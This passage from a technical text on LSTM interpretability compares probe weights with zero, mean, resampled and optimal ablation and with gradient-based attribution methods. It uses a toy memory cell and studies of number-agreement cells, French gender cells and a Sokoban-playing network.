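Zero is the most common replacement value, but its effect depends on which part of the LSTM is replaced. Setting a gate to zero closes it. This erases the previous cell state if it is the forget gate, blocks new content if it is the input gate, and keeps the cell's contents out of the output if it is the output gate. None of these settings is neutral, and a gate whose weighted input is zero has the value $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. A cell state of zero is empty, and in the toy cell it is halfway between the two bits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which ablates parts of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with means.

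The mean over many inputs is one alternative. Another is the component's value on a randomly chosen input, which researchers call resampling. In the toy cell, the three choices have these effects when the analyst applies them at one waiting step:

| Replacement | Forget gate becomes | Bit at recall | Cell state becomes | Bit at recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Lost | 0 | Lost |
| Mean | 1 | Kept | 0 | Lost |
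| Resampled | 1 | Kept | ±2 | Wrong half the time |

Only setting the forget gate to zero shows that the memory depends on it. The gate is always 1 here, so replacing it with its mean or a resampled value changes nothing. Those two replacements test only whether a component's variation matters, and a probe can also use only variation. An analyst who checks the probe's ranking with mean ablation alone will therefore get a score of zero for this gate from both methods.

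That score is consistent with how Li and Janson (2024) define importance in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define a component's importance as what the model loses when the component no longer carries any information about the input, and a constant gate carries none to begin with. They point out that replacing a component's value deletes the original information, which is the effect they want to measure, but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing.

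The toy cell shows how spoofing inflates a score. Zeroing $c$ during the wait changes $h$ at recall by 0.868 for every sequence. Resampling $c$ changes $h$ by 1.735 for the half of the sequences that receive the wrong bit, and not at all for the rest. The mean squared change is twice as large with resampling, although both methods erase the original bit equally.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component with the constant that harms the model least. They compared this method, optimal ablation, with others on GPT-2 small, a Transformer, using a task where the model must name the recipient in a sentence about two people. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as using a resampled value. Most of the damage under the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather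 than the missing information.

Replacing components with zeros can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) keeps only the components that are supposed to produce a Transformer's prediction and replaces everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with resampled values. Zeros inflated the result because they also removed components that worked against the prediction.

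For a gate that is nearly always fully open or fully closed, the mean is a value the gate rarely takes. Suppose a forget gate is open at 90% of steps and closed at the rest, so its mean is 0.9. Holding it at 0.9 over ten waiting steps leaves only 35% of the cell's content, although the real gate would have kept all of it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing a neuron's activation with its most frequent value, which would be 1 for this gate. Taking a separate mean at each sequence position also helps if the gate opens and closes at predictable times.

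No single replacement value suits all six components. It makes sense to clamp each gate open and closed, and also to try its mean. For the candidate, cell state and hidden state, the value from a matched input that differs only in the target, such as the same sentence with a plural subject, works well. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation ranked components most like this matched method, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

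### An effect can be small at first and large later

The toy cell also shows why the time of measurement matters. Each row of this table makes one change at a single waiting step while the cell holds the bit +1:

| Change at one waiting step | Immediate change in $h$ | Change in $h$ at recall |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate from 1 to 0 | 0.096 | 0.868 |
| Cell state from 2 to 0 | 0.096 | 0.868 |
| Hidden state from 0.096 to 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
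| Output gate from 0.1 to 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Input gate from 0 to 1, with candidate −1 | 0.020 | 0.182 |

At the waiting step, changing any of the first four components has an equally small effect. Measuring only at that step would miss that, by recall, two of the changes have destroyed the memory and the other two have no remaining effect. In a trained LSTM, zeroing the hidden state could also do lasting damage, because the hidden state helps set the gates at the next step.

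Zero-ablating the input gate in the last row would have no effect at this step, because the gate is already closed. It still matters during the wait, because leaving it open for three steps with a candidate of −1 would flip the stored bit. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) reports that the forget gates in its trained LSTMs opened wider at uninformative inputs as training went on, but that the average forget gate alone doesn't determine whether a cell keeps its content, because the input gate and candidate can overwrite it.

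### Two number cells and a set of syntax cells

Lakretz and colleagues found their two number cells by fixing each of the language model's 1,300 units at zero in turn. They counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. These are accuracies in percent, where a dash marks a drop of less than 10%:

| Sentences | Intact model | Plural cell ablated | Singular cell ablated |
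|---|---|---|---|
| Subject directly before the verb | 100 | – | – |
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural subject, plural noun in between | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Singular subject, singular noun in between | 99.2 | – | – |
| Mixed sentences from a corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

No other unit, when ablated, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the difficult sentences. Both cells are in the second layer, and Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held for models with other random starting weights. Finding the cells depended on the choice of test sentences, because ablation on the corpus sentences alone would have missed the singular cell, and ablation on the easiest sentences would have missed both.

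The model's other units also store number, but only until the next noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such cells in the second layer. Each one's connections to the output favour either singular or plural verb forms, as those of the two long-distance cells do. Ablating any single unit did not harm performance on the easy sentences, but ablating all ten together did significantly more harm than ablating random sets of ten units (1,000 sets, $p < 0.01$ for every easy sentence type).

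The long-distance cells almost always held the correct information about the subject, even when the model chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the ten short-range cells had interfered. If so, a probe on the long-distance cells could be more accurate than the model, because the model's verb choice doesn't always match the information in those cells.

Their search for syntax cells began with probe weights instead. The gates of the number cells have to open and close at the right words, so Lakretz and colleagues expected other cells to track sentence structure and control them. They took the candidates from their regression for syntactic depth. Its cutoff of three standard deviations proves little by itself, because about 3.5 of 1,300 normally distributed weights would pass it by chance. They therefore ablated the selected cells together and compared the result with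 1,000 random sets of the same size:

| Sentences | p-value |
|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | < 0.001 |
| Singular subject, plural noun and adverb in between | 0.011 |
| Mixed sentences from a corpus | 0.024 |
| Plural subject, singular noun and adverb in between | 0.034 |
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 0.052 |

With a Bonferroni correction for five tests, only the smallest of these p-values would remain below 0.05. All five results point in the same direction, but they come from one model and one set of cells. Lakretz and colleagues give no accuracies for this test, so the size of the effect is unclear.

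They then looked at how the selected cells behave and found one, unit 1150, with a remarkably clear pattern. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and drops right afterwards, even when the sentence contains another clause with its own verb. They compared its connections to the number cells' gates with all the other incoming connections. These are the z-scores, or distances from the average in standard deviations:

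| Connection from unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plural cell | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Singular cell | 11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is active, it pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, the same settings the toy cell has during the wait. After the verb, the unit's activity turns negative, so its connections push the gates the other way and the number cells can store the number of a new subject.

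A probe for grammatical number might well have ranked unit 1150 low, since its connections to the output don't distinguish singular from plural verbs. But the number cells appear to depend on it. Lakretz and colleagues found it only because they also probed for syntactic depth, which they chose by considering what information the gates would need.

The connections are strong evidence for this mechanism but not quite a causal test of it, because the experiment ablated the whole set of syntax cells together. The other cells in the set had no clear pattern of activity and no clear links to the number cells. A more direct test would ablate unit 1150 alone, then repeat the ablation with the number cells' gates clamped at their normal values. If clamping restored accuracy, unit 1150 would have to affect accuracy through those gates.

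This is still the best example of how to use probe weights on an LSTM. The analyst uses the weights to shortlist units, then compares the effect of ablating those units with the effect of ablating random sets. The shortlist saves a lot of work when there are thousands of units, but it can't include a gate that never varies. An analyst studying whole components doesn't need a shortlist, because all six can be ablated or clamped.

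### Gender cells in French LSTMs

Later work found similar cells for another grammatical feature. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia, also with two layers of 650 cells. They ablated each unit in turn and tested whether the model still matched adjectives and participles to the gender of a noun. Each network had between one and five units whose ablation seriously disrupted agreement, by over 40% in some sentences with a distracting noun. The study supports the idea that LSTMs concentrate some information in a few cells, but it didn't use probe weights, so it isn't evidence that a probe would find those cells.

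Ablation disrupted agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the network's default and that it may be stored redundantly or diffusely. A network that had lost all information about gender and defaulted to the masculine form would score 100% on masculine nouns and 0% on feminine ones. Unchanged accuracy on masculine nouns is therefore weak evidence that a unit carries no information about them, and average accuracy over both genders better measures what the ablation destroyed.

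### Do large weights go with large ablation effects?

In the thesis *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, Conan (2025) found good agreement between probe weights and ablation, though in a feed-forward network rather than an LSTM. The network predicted a patient's outcome and probability of treatment from ten variables. One variable was a strong confounder, meaning that it influenced both the outcome and the probability of treatment. Linear probes for this variable explained 95% of its variance in the first shared layer and 69% in the last.

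Conan then sorted the neurons in each layer by the size of their probe coefficients. Zeroing the top 10% consistently shifted the network-based estimate of the treatment's effect, while zeroing the bottom 10% or a random 10% shifted it much less. Zeroing successive bands of neurons, from the lowest-ranked to the highest, showed the same trend. But the data were synthetic and designed so that the confounder was essential to both predictions. A network that learned the task had to use the confounder, so the neurons that carried information about it were likely to be ones the network used. This need not hold for a target such as syntactic depth in a language model.

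Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the network's own weights rather than the weights of a probe. They ranked connections by absolute weight and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. When they removed the top 10% by weight and retrained the rest, accuracy didn't recover. In their larger networks, this lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%, and retraining made up almost completely for the loss of the other large weights.

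Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing one connection in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. This makes the ablation ranking partly random, which lowers its overlap with any other ranking. Their results are also about connections, not units or probes. A probe's weights, unlike the network's own, play no part in computing the network's output. If size is an unreliable guide to importance even for the network's own weights, there is little reason to trust it for a probe's weights without a test.

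The amount of information a unit carries doesn't reliably predict how much the network depends on it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews ablation experiments on image classifiers in which units that responded selectively to one class were hardly more important than other units. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) offers a partial explanation from small feed-forward networks. Within a layer, ablating the units that carried the most information about the class generally did the most damage, at least with one common activation function, but across layers the relationship was weak or even reversed, because deeper units carried more information but were also more redundant.

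The same could happen in an LSTM if the analyst pools layers or components. In the number-agreement probes of Giulianelli and colleagues, second-layer units carried more information than first-layer units, but that doesn't make each one harder to replace. The analyst can avoid this problem by comparing probe weights with ablation effects separately within each component and layer.

### Gates and channels in a network that plays Sokoban

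The most direct test of whole gates comes from the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. In the first of the network's three runs before each move, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its mean, in all three layers at once:

| Component replaced by its mean | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.66% |
| Cell state | 21.28% |
| Input gate, candidate, output gate or hidden state | 100% in each case |

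The forget gate clearly ranks last, but the four components at the bottom of the table can't be ranked against each other, because replacing any one of them makes the network fail. A weaker intervention, such as replacing a component in only one layer, might separate them. The 100% for the output gate may also not apply to an ordinary LSTM. This network's output gate can be negative, so its mean could be close to zero, which would shut off the hidden state.

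The forget gate's small effect also depends on the replacement value. Fixing the gate at its mean still lets part of the old cell state through. Setting it to 0 would discard the old cell state completely, so the drop would probably be closer to the cell state's 21% than to 3%. The experiment therefore shows that this network hardly needs to vary its forget gate from one input to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues found one exception, a group of channels that use the gate to build up the signal for the next move.

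The cell state is also less important in this network than one might expect of an LSTM's memory. Most of the information from earlier steps reaches the next step through the hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that the network still uses information from earlier steps, even though it can often do without the old cell state. A ranking from this network would be a poor guide to the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, where open forget gates preserve the number cells' content.

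Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their division of the hidden state into 59 channels that hold the plan and 37 that don't. To erase a channel's memory without giving the network values that never occurred in training, they set only the channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the current value from the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% for the plan channels and by 10.5% for the others. To compare groups of equal size, they also ablated 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which caused a drop of 41.3%.

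In the earlier comparison, edits for player moves succeeded 21% of the time with the probe's direction and 53% with the hand-identified channels. Both rates probably understate how much these channels matter, because the test included all moves and, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the channels for player moves control the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box. Edits to the channels that pass the chosen move to the output succeeded in 99.7% of cases. The gap between the probe and the hand-identified channels remains, since both were tested on the same moves.

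### Backup units and joint effects

Ablation can also be misleading, most often because another unit compensates for the missing one. Suppose two cells each store the same bit as ±2, and the network outputs the sign of their sum. Zeroing one cell leaves a sum of ±2, so the output is still always right. Ablating the cells one at a time would therefore give each cell a score of zero, even though zeroing both reduces the network to guessing.

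Unlike zeroing, resampling one cell in this example lowers the network's accuracy, from 100% to 75%. When the cell receives its value from another sequence, the two cells have opposite values half the time. Their sum is then zero, and the network's output is a guess. Zeroing shows that the network doesn't need the cell as long as the other one works, but resampling shows that the network does use it. Li and Janson want to avoid false information when measuring importance, but here it helps reveal that use.

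Components that work in sequence have the opposite problem. The toy cell loses the bit if the input gate is closed at both write steps, the forget gate during the wait, or the output gate at recall. Each closure lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, and closing all three together lowers it by the same amount. The separate losses add up to 150 points, so they can't be read as each gate's share of the performance.

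Amjad and colleagues describe a case where two units matter only in combination. Each unit takes one of two values, and the class depends on whether the values match, so neither value alone is related to the class. A linear probe would find nothing, whether trained on one unit or both, but ablating either unit would reduce the network to guessing. Multiplication can produce this pattern. The hidden state of the Sokoban network is the product of two quantities that can each be positive or negative, so its sign depends on whether their signs match.

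Redundancy also explains why a small set of units can be enough for a task even when a much larger set must be ablated to make the task impossible. In one 500-unit layer of an image classifier, Amjad and colleagues found that about 100 units were enough for full accuracy, but that they had to ablate about 250 to destroy it. A top-k test would give the smaller number. To find the larger one, they ablated units cumulatively in ranked order. They prefer this to ablating single units, which often has a negligible effect in networks with many redundant units.

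The number of possible combinations limits joint ablation in an LSTM. The 3,900 units of a 650-cell layer form about 7.6 million pairs, but the six components have only 63 combinations, so an analyst can test them all. Among units, the most promising groups to ablate together are those with strongly correlated activations, because these units are the most likely to back each other up. Some of them may have small probe weights, so the analyst should choose the group by correlation rather than by weight.

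## Comparing probe weights with attribution methods

Unlike probe weights, attribution methods take into account how the network gets from the recorded activations to its own output. They divide one of the network's outputs, such as the difference between its scores for two verb forms, among its inputs or internal parts. The analyst has to choose the output but does not need a labelled target or a probe.

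The size of a standardised probe weight is itself an attribution score, but for the probe's output instead of the network's. For any linear function, the usual attribution for unit $j$ is $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, where $x'_j$ is a baseline value. If the baseline is the unit's mean, the root mean square of this score over all recordings is $\lvert w_j\rvert\sigma_j$, which is the size of the standardised weight.

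### Gradients and the flat part of tanh

The cheapest attribution score is gradient times activation. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the output with respect to every unit, and the analyst multiplies each derivative by the unit's value. In the toy cell that stores one bit, $c = 2$ and $o = 0.9$ at recall, so

$$
\frac{\partial h}{\partial c} = o\,(1-\tanh^2 c) = 0.9 \times 0.0707 \approx 0.064.
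$$

Gradient times activation is then 0.127, but setting $c$ to zero changes $h$ by 0.868, nearly seven times as much. The two differ because tanh is almost flat at 2, so small changes in $c$ hardly affect $h$, even though emptying the cell brings $h$ to zero. For a cell that has counted to 5, the score would be only 0.0008, while emptying the cell would change $h$ by 0.9.

The score can also be too large. Suppose a gate's weighted input rises from −6 to 0, which opens the gate from about 0 to 0.5. The sigmoid's slope at 0 is 0.25, so multiplying the slope by the change in input gives 1.5, but a gate's value can change by at most 1.

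Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual value and multiplies the average by the distance:

$$
\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .
$$

With $o$ fixed at 0.9 and a baseline of $c = 0$, this gives $0.9\,(\tanh 2 - \tanh 0) = 0.868$, which matches the effect of zeroing $c$. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The integral has to be approximated, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

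When only one unit differs from the baseline, integrated gradients equals the effect of replacing that unit with its baseline value. It gives more information than ablation only when several units change together and the analyst wants to divide the total effect among them.

### The baseline can decide the ranking

The baseline has the same role in attribution as the replacement value in ablation. These are integrated-gradients scores for the toy cell at recall, with four different baselines:

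| Baseline ($o$, $c$) | What it represents | Score for $o$ | Score for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0 | Open gate, empty cell | 0 | 0.868 |
| 0.9, −2 | The opposite bit at recall | 0 | 1.735 |
| 0.1, 2 | The waiting step | 0.771 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0 | Nearly closed gate, empty cell | 0.530 | 0.338 |

The opposite bit is a good baseline for finding where the cell holds the bit, and the waiting step is a good one for finding what releases it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, which doesn't determine the choice here because the output is exactly zero for the baselines in both the first and last rows. The cell state ranks first with one of these baselines, and the output gate ranks first with the other.

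The scores also depend on the path from the baseline. In the last row, the Shapley value would give 0.386 to $o$ and 0.482 to $c$, which reverses their ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables equally. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of axioms instead. Completeness can't identify the right division because it also holds for other paths (*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, 2025).

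### Conductance

In a running network, gates and states don't move along straight lines. They change because the input changes. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore extended integrated gradients to hidden units with a score called conductance. It moves the network's input from baseline to actual value and measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through each unit. For a unit $y$, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the original formula simplifies to

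$$
\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .
$$

To compute a unit's conductance, the analyst changes the input in small steps, multiplies the change in the unit at each step by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, and adds up the products. A gate that stays constant as the input changes has a conductance of zero. The toy cell's forget gate is always 1, so conductance misses it, as a probe does. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $f = 0$ at one waiting step would give the gate the full 0.868.

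The conductances of all the units in one complete layer add up to the total change in output, but those of an LSTM's six components do not, because some components feed into others. In the toy cell at recall, $h$ is the output, so its conductance equals the whole change. If $o$ is fixed, the conductance of $c$ also equals the whole change, and adding the two counts it twice. In a one-layer LSTM, the conductances of $c_t$ and $h_t$ do add up to the total change if the inputs after step $t$ stay fixed and the conductance of $c_t$ covers only its direct effect on $c_{t+1}$. Standard gradient software also includes the effect of $c_t$ through $h_t$, which the analyst has to exclude.

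Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier and a sentiment classifier, both convolutional networks. They compared several scores with the effect of ablating single filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places. They also trained linear classifiers on only the filters that each score ranked highest, using four sets of five image classes:

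| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentiment | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 69% | 88% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 57% | 84% |
| Average gradient | 0.49 | −0.43 | 49% | 73% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 47% | 60% |

Gradient times activation agreed best with ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this agreement partly an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The average gradient did badly because it leaves out how much each unit's activation changes, and raw probe weights leave this out too.

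In a similar test on a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated the 10% of units furthest from their baseline. Multiplying each unit's gradient by its distance from the baseline predicted the effect about as well as conductance did, and took 14 seconds instead of 564. They warn that this may not hold for other models, because saturation can make plain gradients misleading. LSTMs are one example, since their gates and states pass through sigmoid and tanh, which can saturate.

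### Adding up past writes

The LSTM equations also allow an exact decomposition without gradients. If the cell state starts at zero, applying $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ repeatedly gives

$$
c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Bigr) \odot i_j \odot g_j .
$$

Each past candidate contributes to the cell state in proportion to its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. In the toy cell, each of the two writes contributes 1 to the final value of 2. If the forget gate were 0.9 for the next 20 steps, about 12% of a write would remain.

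Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* that this sum accounts for most of an LSTM's performance. When they trained language models whose candidate depended only on the current word and not on the previous hidden state, perplexity improved from 83.9 to 80.5. Training without the gates and memory cell worsened it to 140.9. These are newly trained networks, so the results don't rank the components of an existing one.

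Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the sum to score words. Their simpler method credits each word with the change in $\tanh(c)$ when the network reads it. This ignores later forgetting, and they found that it often produced a considerable number of false positives. Their better method multiplies each write by the later forget gates before applying tanh. A three-word example with an open output gate shows the difference:

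| Word | $f$ | $i \times g$ | $c$ afterwards | Change in $\tanh(c)$ | Score with later forget gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.762 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.462 |

Each column of scores adds up to the final output of 0.462. The simpler method gives word 1 the largest positive score, although the cell retains nothing from that word.

To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases that consistently scored high and built a classifier that only looks for those phrases. They compared the two methods with the size of the gradient for each word. These are the accuracies in percent on restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp, on sentences from film reviews, and on questions about films:

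| Source of the phrases | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | Film questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes with later forget gates | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Change in $\tanh(c)$ | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Gradient | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |
| Full LSTM, for comparison | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |

Including the forget gates helped on the Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, but not on single sentences. Murdoch and Szlam attribute this difference to longer texts having more opportunities for false positives.

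Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, reached a similar result with a more direct test. They took 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher attribution score, and measured how far the probability of the LSTM's predicted class fell. The average fall was 0.318 with their method, which accounts for forgetting, 0.207 with a version that does not, and 0.253 with integrated gradients. Their method is only approximate for LSTMs because it works on the hidden state and treats $h/o$ as if it were $c$.

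The sum for $c_T$ is exact, but there is more than one way to divide the hidden state among the writes. In the toy cell, Murdoch and Szlam's method gives the two identical writes 0.685 and 0.182 at recall, because the cell is already on the flatter part of tanh when the second write is added. Integrated gradients from an empty cell would give each write 0.434.

All these scores also treat the gates as given, although earlier words help set them. For this reason, word 2 in the example scores zero even though it erased the cell. Contextual decomposition, a later method, splits both the gates and the states into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) explains that this creates products of the two parts, which the analyst must assign to one part or the other.

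Gradients avoid this problem because they include a word's effect on later gates. In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018) computed the gradient of an LSTM's cell state with respect to words read up to 29 steps earlier. On average, a word's influence fell sharply over about five words, but some remained after more than 20. These gradients measure a word's effect on the cell state, but they don't show whether the output depends on that effect.

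### Influence paths through individual gates

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020), Lu, Mardziel and colleagues traced how a subject's grammatical number reaches the choice of verb. They used the same two-layer language model and test sentences as Lakretz and colleagues. For the baseline, they replaced the subject's embedding with the midpoint between its singular and plural embeddings. The output was the correct verb form's score minus the incorrect form's score.

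By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the subject is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. There are 16 paths when the verb directly follows the subject, 6,946 when a phrase such as "near the cars" comes between them, and 41,561 when an adverb is added. The same path had the largest positive attribution in every sentence type. It runs from the subject through the first layer's $g$, $c$ and $h$ to the second layer's $g$ and $c$, stays in that cell state until the verb, and leaves through $h$.

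This main path carried 47% of all positive attribution for singular subjects directly before the verb, and 33% for plural ones. When a phrase and an adverb separated the subject from the verb, the path's share fell to 7% for singular subjects and 3% for plural ones. Lu and colleagues point out that even 3% is a large share for one of more than 40,000 paths. But the remaining 97% of the positive attribution was on other paths, so their conclusion that agreement is concentrated on one path needs further evidence.

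They provide some by holding parts of the network at their average values. To keep only the subject's main path, they let $g$ vary at the subject in both layers and fixed every other gate and candidate at its average. These are accuracies averaged over singular and plural nouns:

| Parts left to vary | Phrase in between | Phrase and adverb in between |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
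| Only the intervening noun's main path | 48% | 50% |
| All except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| All except the intervening noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

The subject's main path is necessary, since the model is close to guessing without it. It isn't sufficient for full performance, because accuracy with that path alone is 17 to 27 points below the full model's. The last row shows that the intervening noun interferes with the choice of verb. In sentences with a phrase between the subject and verb, removing the intervening noun's path raised accuracy from 74% to 94% when the subject was singular and that noun was plural.

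The main path includes no gates, but this doesn't mean that the network can do without them. Within one layer, the derivative along the part of the path that stays in the cell state is

$$
\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial g_j} = o_T\,(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Bigr)\, i_j .
$$

All three gates are multipliers, so closing any of them would block the path. But a path through a gate scores high only if the subject's number changes that gate's value, so influence paths trace information about the subject without identifying the gates that only let it through. Fixing the gates at their averages still lets information through, so the 70% accuracy doesn't measure how much the network depends on them.

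### Rankings from connections and test signals

Hidden units can also be ranked by the network's own weights, without a probe or labels. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* counts each unit's unusually large weights into the input and forget gates. In the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the unit with the most such weights was their syntax unit, number 1150.

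*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* also identifies nine "controller" units with many strong connections to one another, and ten "integrator" units that keep context for a long time but whose connections are more ordinary. Ablating the controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word more than ablating random units did. Ablating the integrators lowered it less than random ablation did overall, but slightly more at the last word of a sentence.

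The link between strong connections and long memory was modest in this model (a correlation of 0.31) and absent in a 100-unit LSTM and a GRU. The count also compares each weight only with the same unit's other weights, so a unit with uniformly strong connections would score zero, and a unit with a few large weights could score high even if its activation hardly varied.

In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), Hasani, Amini and colleagues ranked cells by their responses to test signals. They separated each cell from its trained network, fed it a sudden step and a sine wave, and measured how far and how fast its output moved. They then ablated cells one at a time in 128-cell networks trained on four tasks. In the networks for handwritten digits and carbon dioxide levels, cells with larger responses tended to matter more. In the network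 for stock prices, this pattern was clear mainly for cells with extreme responses.

In the fourth network, which classified protein structure, ablating any one cell had about the same effect as ablating any other. Hasani and colleagues say that the response scores had predicted this, but the published figures don't support that well. The sine-wave responses had a standard deviation of 0.22 around a mean of 0.68, not very different from 0.30 around 0.73 in the digit network, where response size did matter. Testing cells in isolation also removes the signals that normally control their gates. For example, a number cell without input from unit 1150 might not hold its content.

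### When the methods disagree

Each method answers a different question:

| Method | Question answered | Labelled target | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | What the probe relies on | Needed | One run over the data and one fit | Ranks suppressors high and redundant copies low |
| Activation pattern | Where the probe's output appears | Needed | One covariance calculation after the fit | Includes parts that the network doesn't use |
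| Ablation | What changes if a value is replaced | Needed only to measure accuracy | One run for each part and replacement value | Misses parts that have a backup |
| Gradient times activation | How the output responds to small changes, scaled by the activation | Not needed | One backward pass per example | Near zero where tanh or a sigmoid is flat |
| Integrated gradients and conductance | How much of the change from a baseline to credit to each part | Not needed | 20 to 300 backward passes per example | Depends on the baseline and path |
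| Influence paths | Which route an input's effect takes | Not needed, but the analyst must choose an input to vary | Number of paths grows exponentially with the distance | Gives no credit to gates that only keep a route open |

Some disagreements between methods only reflect how the analyst set up the comparison. Before interpreting a disagreement, the analyst should check that every method uses the same units, inputs and time steps, that the attribution baseline is the same value that replaces activations in ablation, and that the attributed output corresponds to the probe's target. If a unit scores low on gradient times activation but high on integrated gradients, the likely cause is saturation, and the low score can be ignored.

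The comparison is more informative when a unit has a large probe weight but little attribution and no ablation effect. If its activation pattern is also near zero, the unit is probably a suppressor. If the pattern is large, the unit carries information about the target that the network may not use for this output. If a unit has almost no probe weight but clamping it has a large effect, this suggests the unit is a gate that preserves or releases content without carrying any itself.

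High attribution with a small ablation effect suggests that another unit carries the same information. In the earlier example, two cells store the same bit, both have the value 2, and the output is $\tanh(c_1 + c_2)$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each cell 0.50, but zeroing one lowers the output by only 0.035. The scores add up to the effect of zeroing both cells, but they don't predict the effect of zeroing one.

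The two studies of number agreement disagree about when the two number cells matter. Lu and colleagues found that these cells had the most attribution along the main path for both singular and plural subjects, even when the verb came directly after the subject. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated the cells, each mattered for only one number, and neither mattered much in those short sentences. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral replacement value for an ablated cell. They also conclude that only these two cells matter in the short sentences, but they compared cells only within the main path. Ablating the ten short-range number cells together reduced accuracy in the short sentences, so those cells probably act as a backup.
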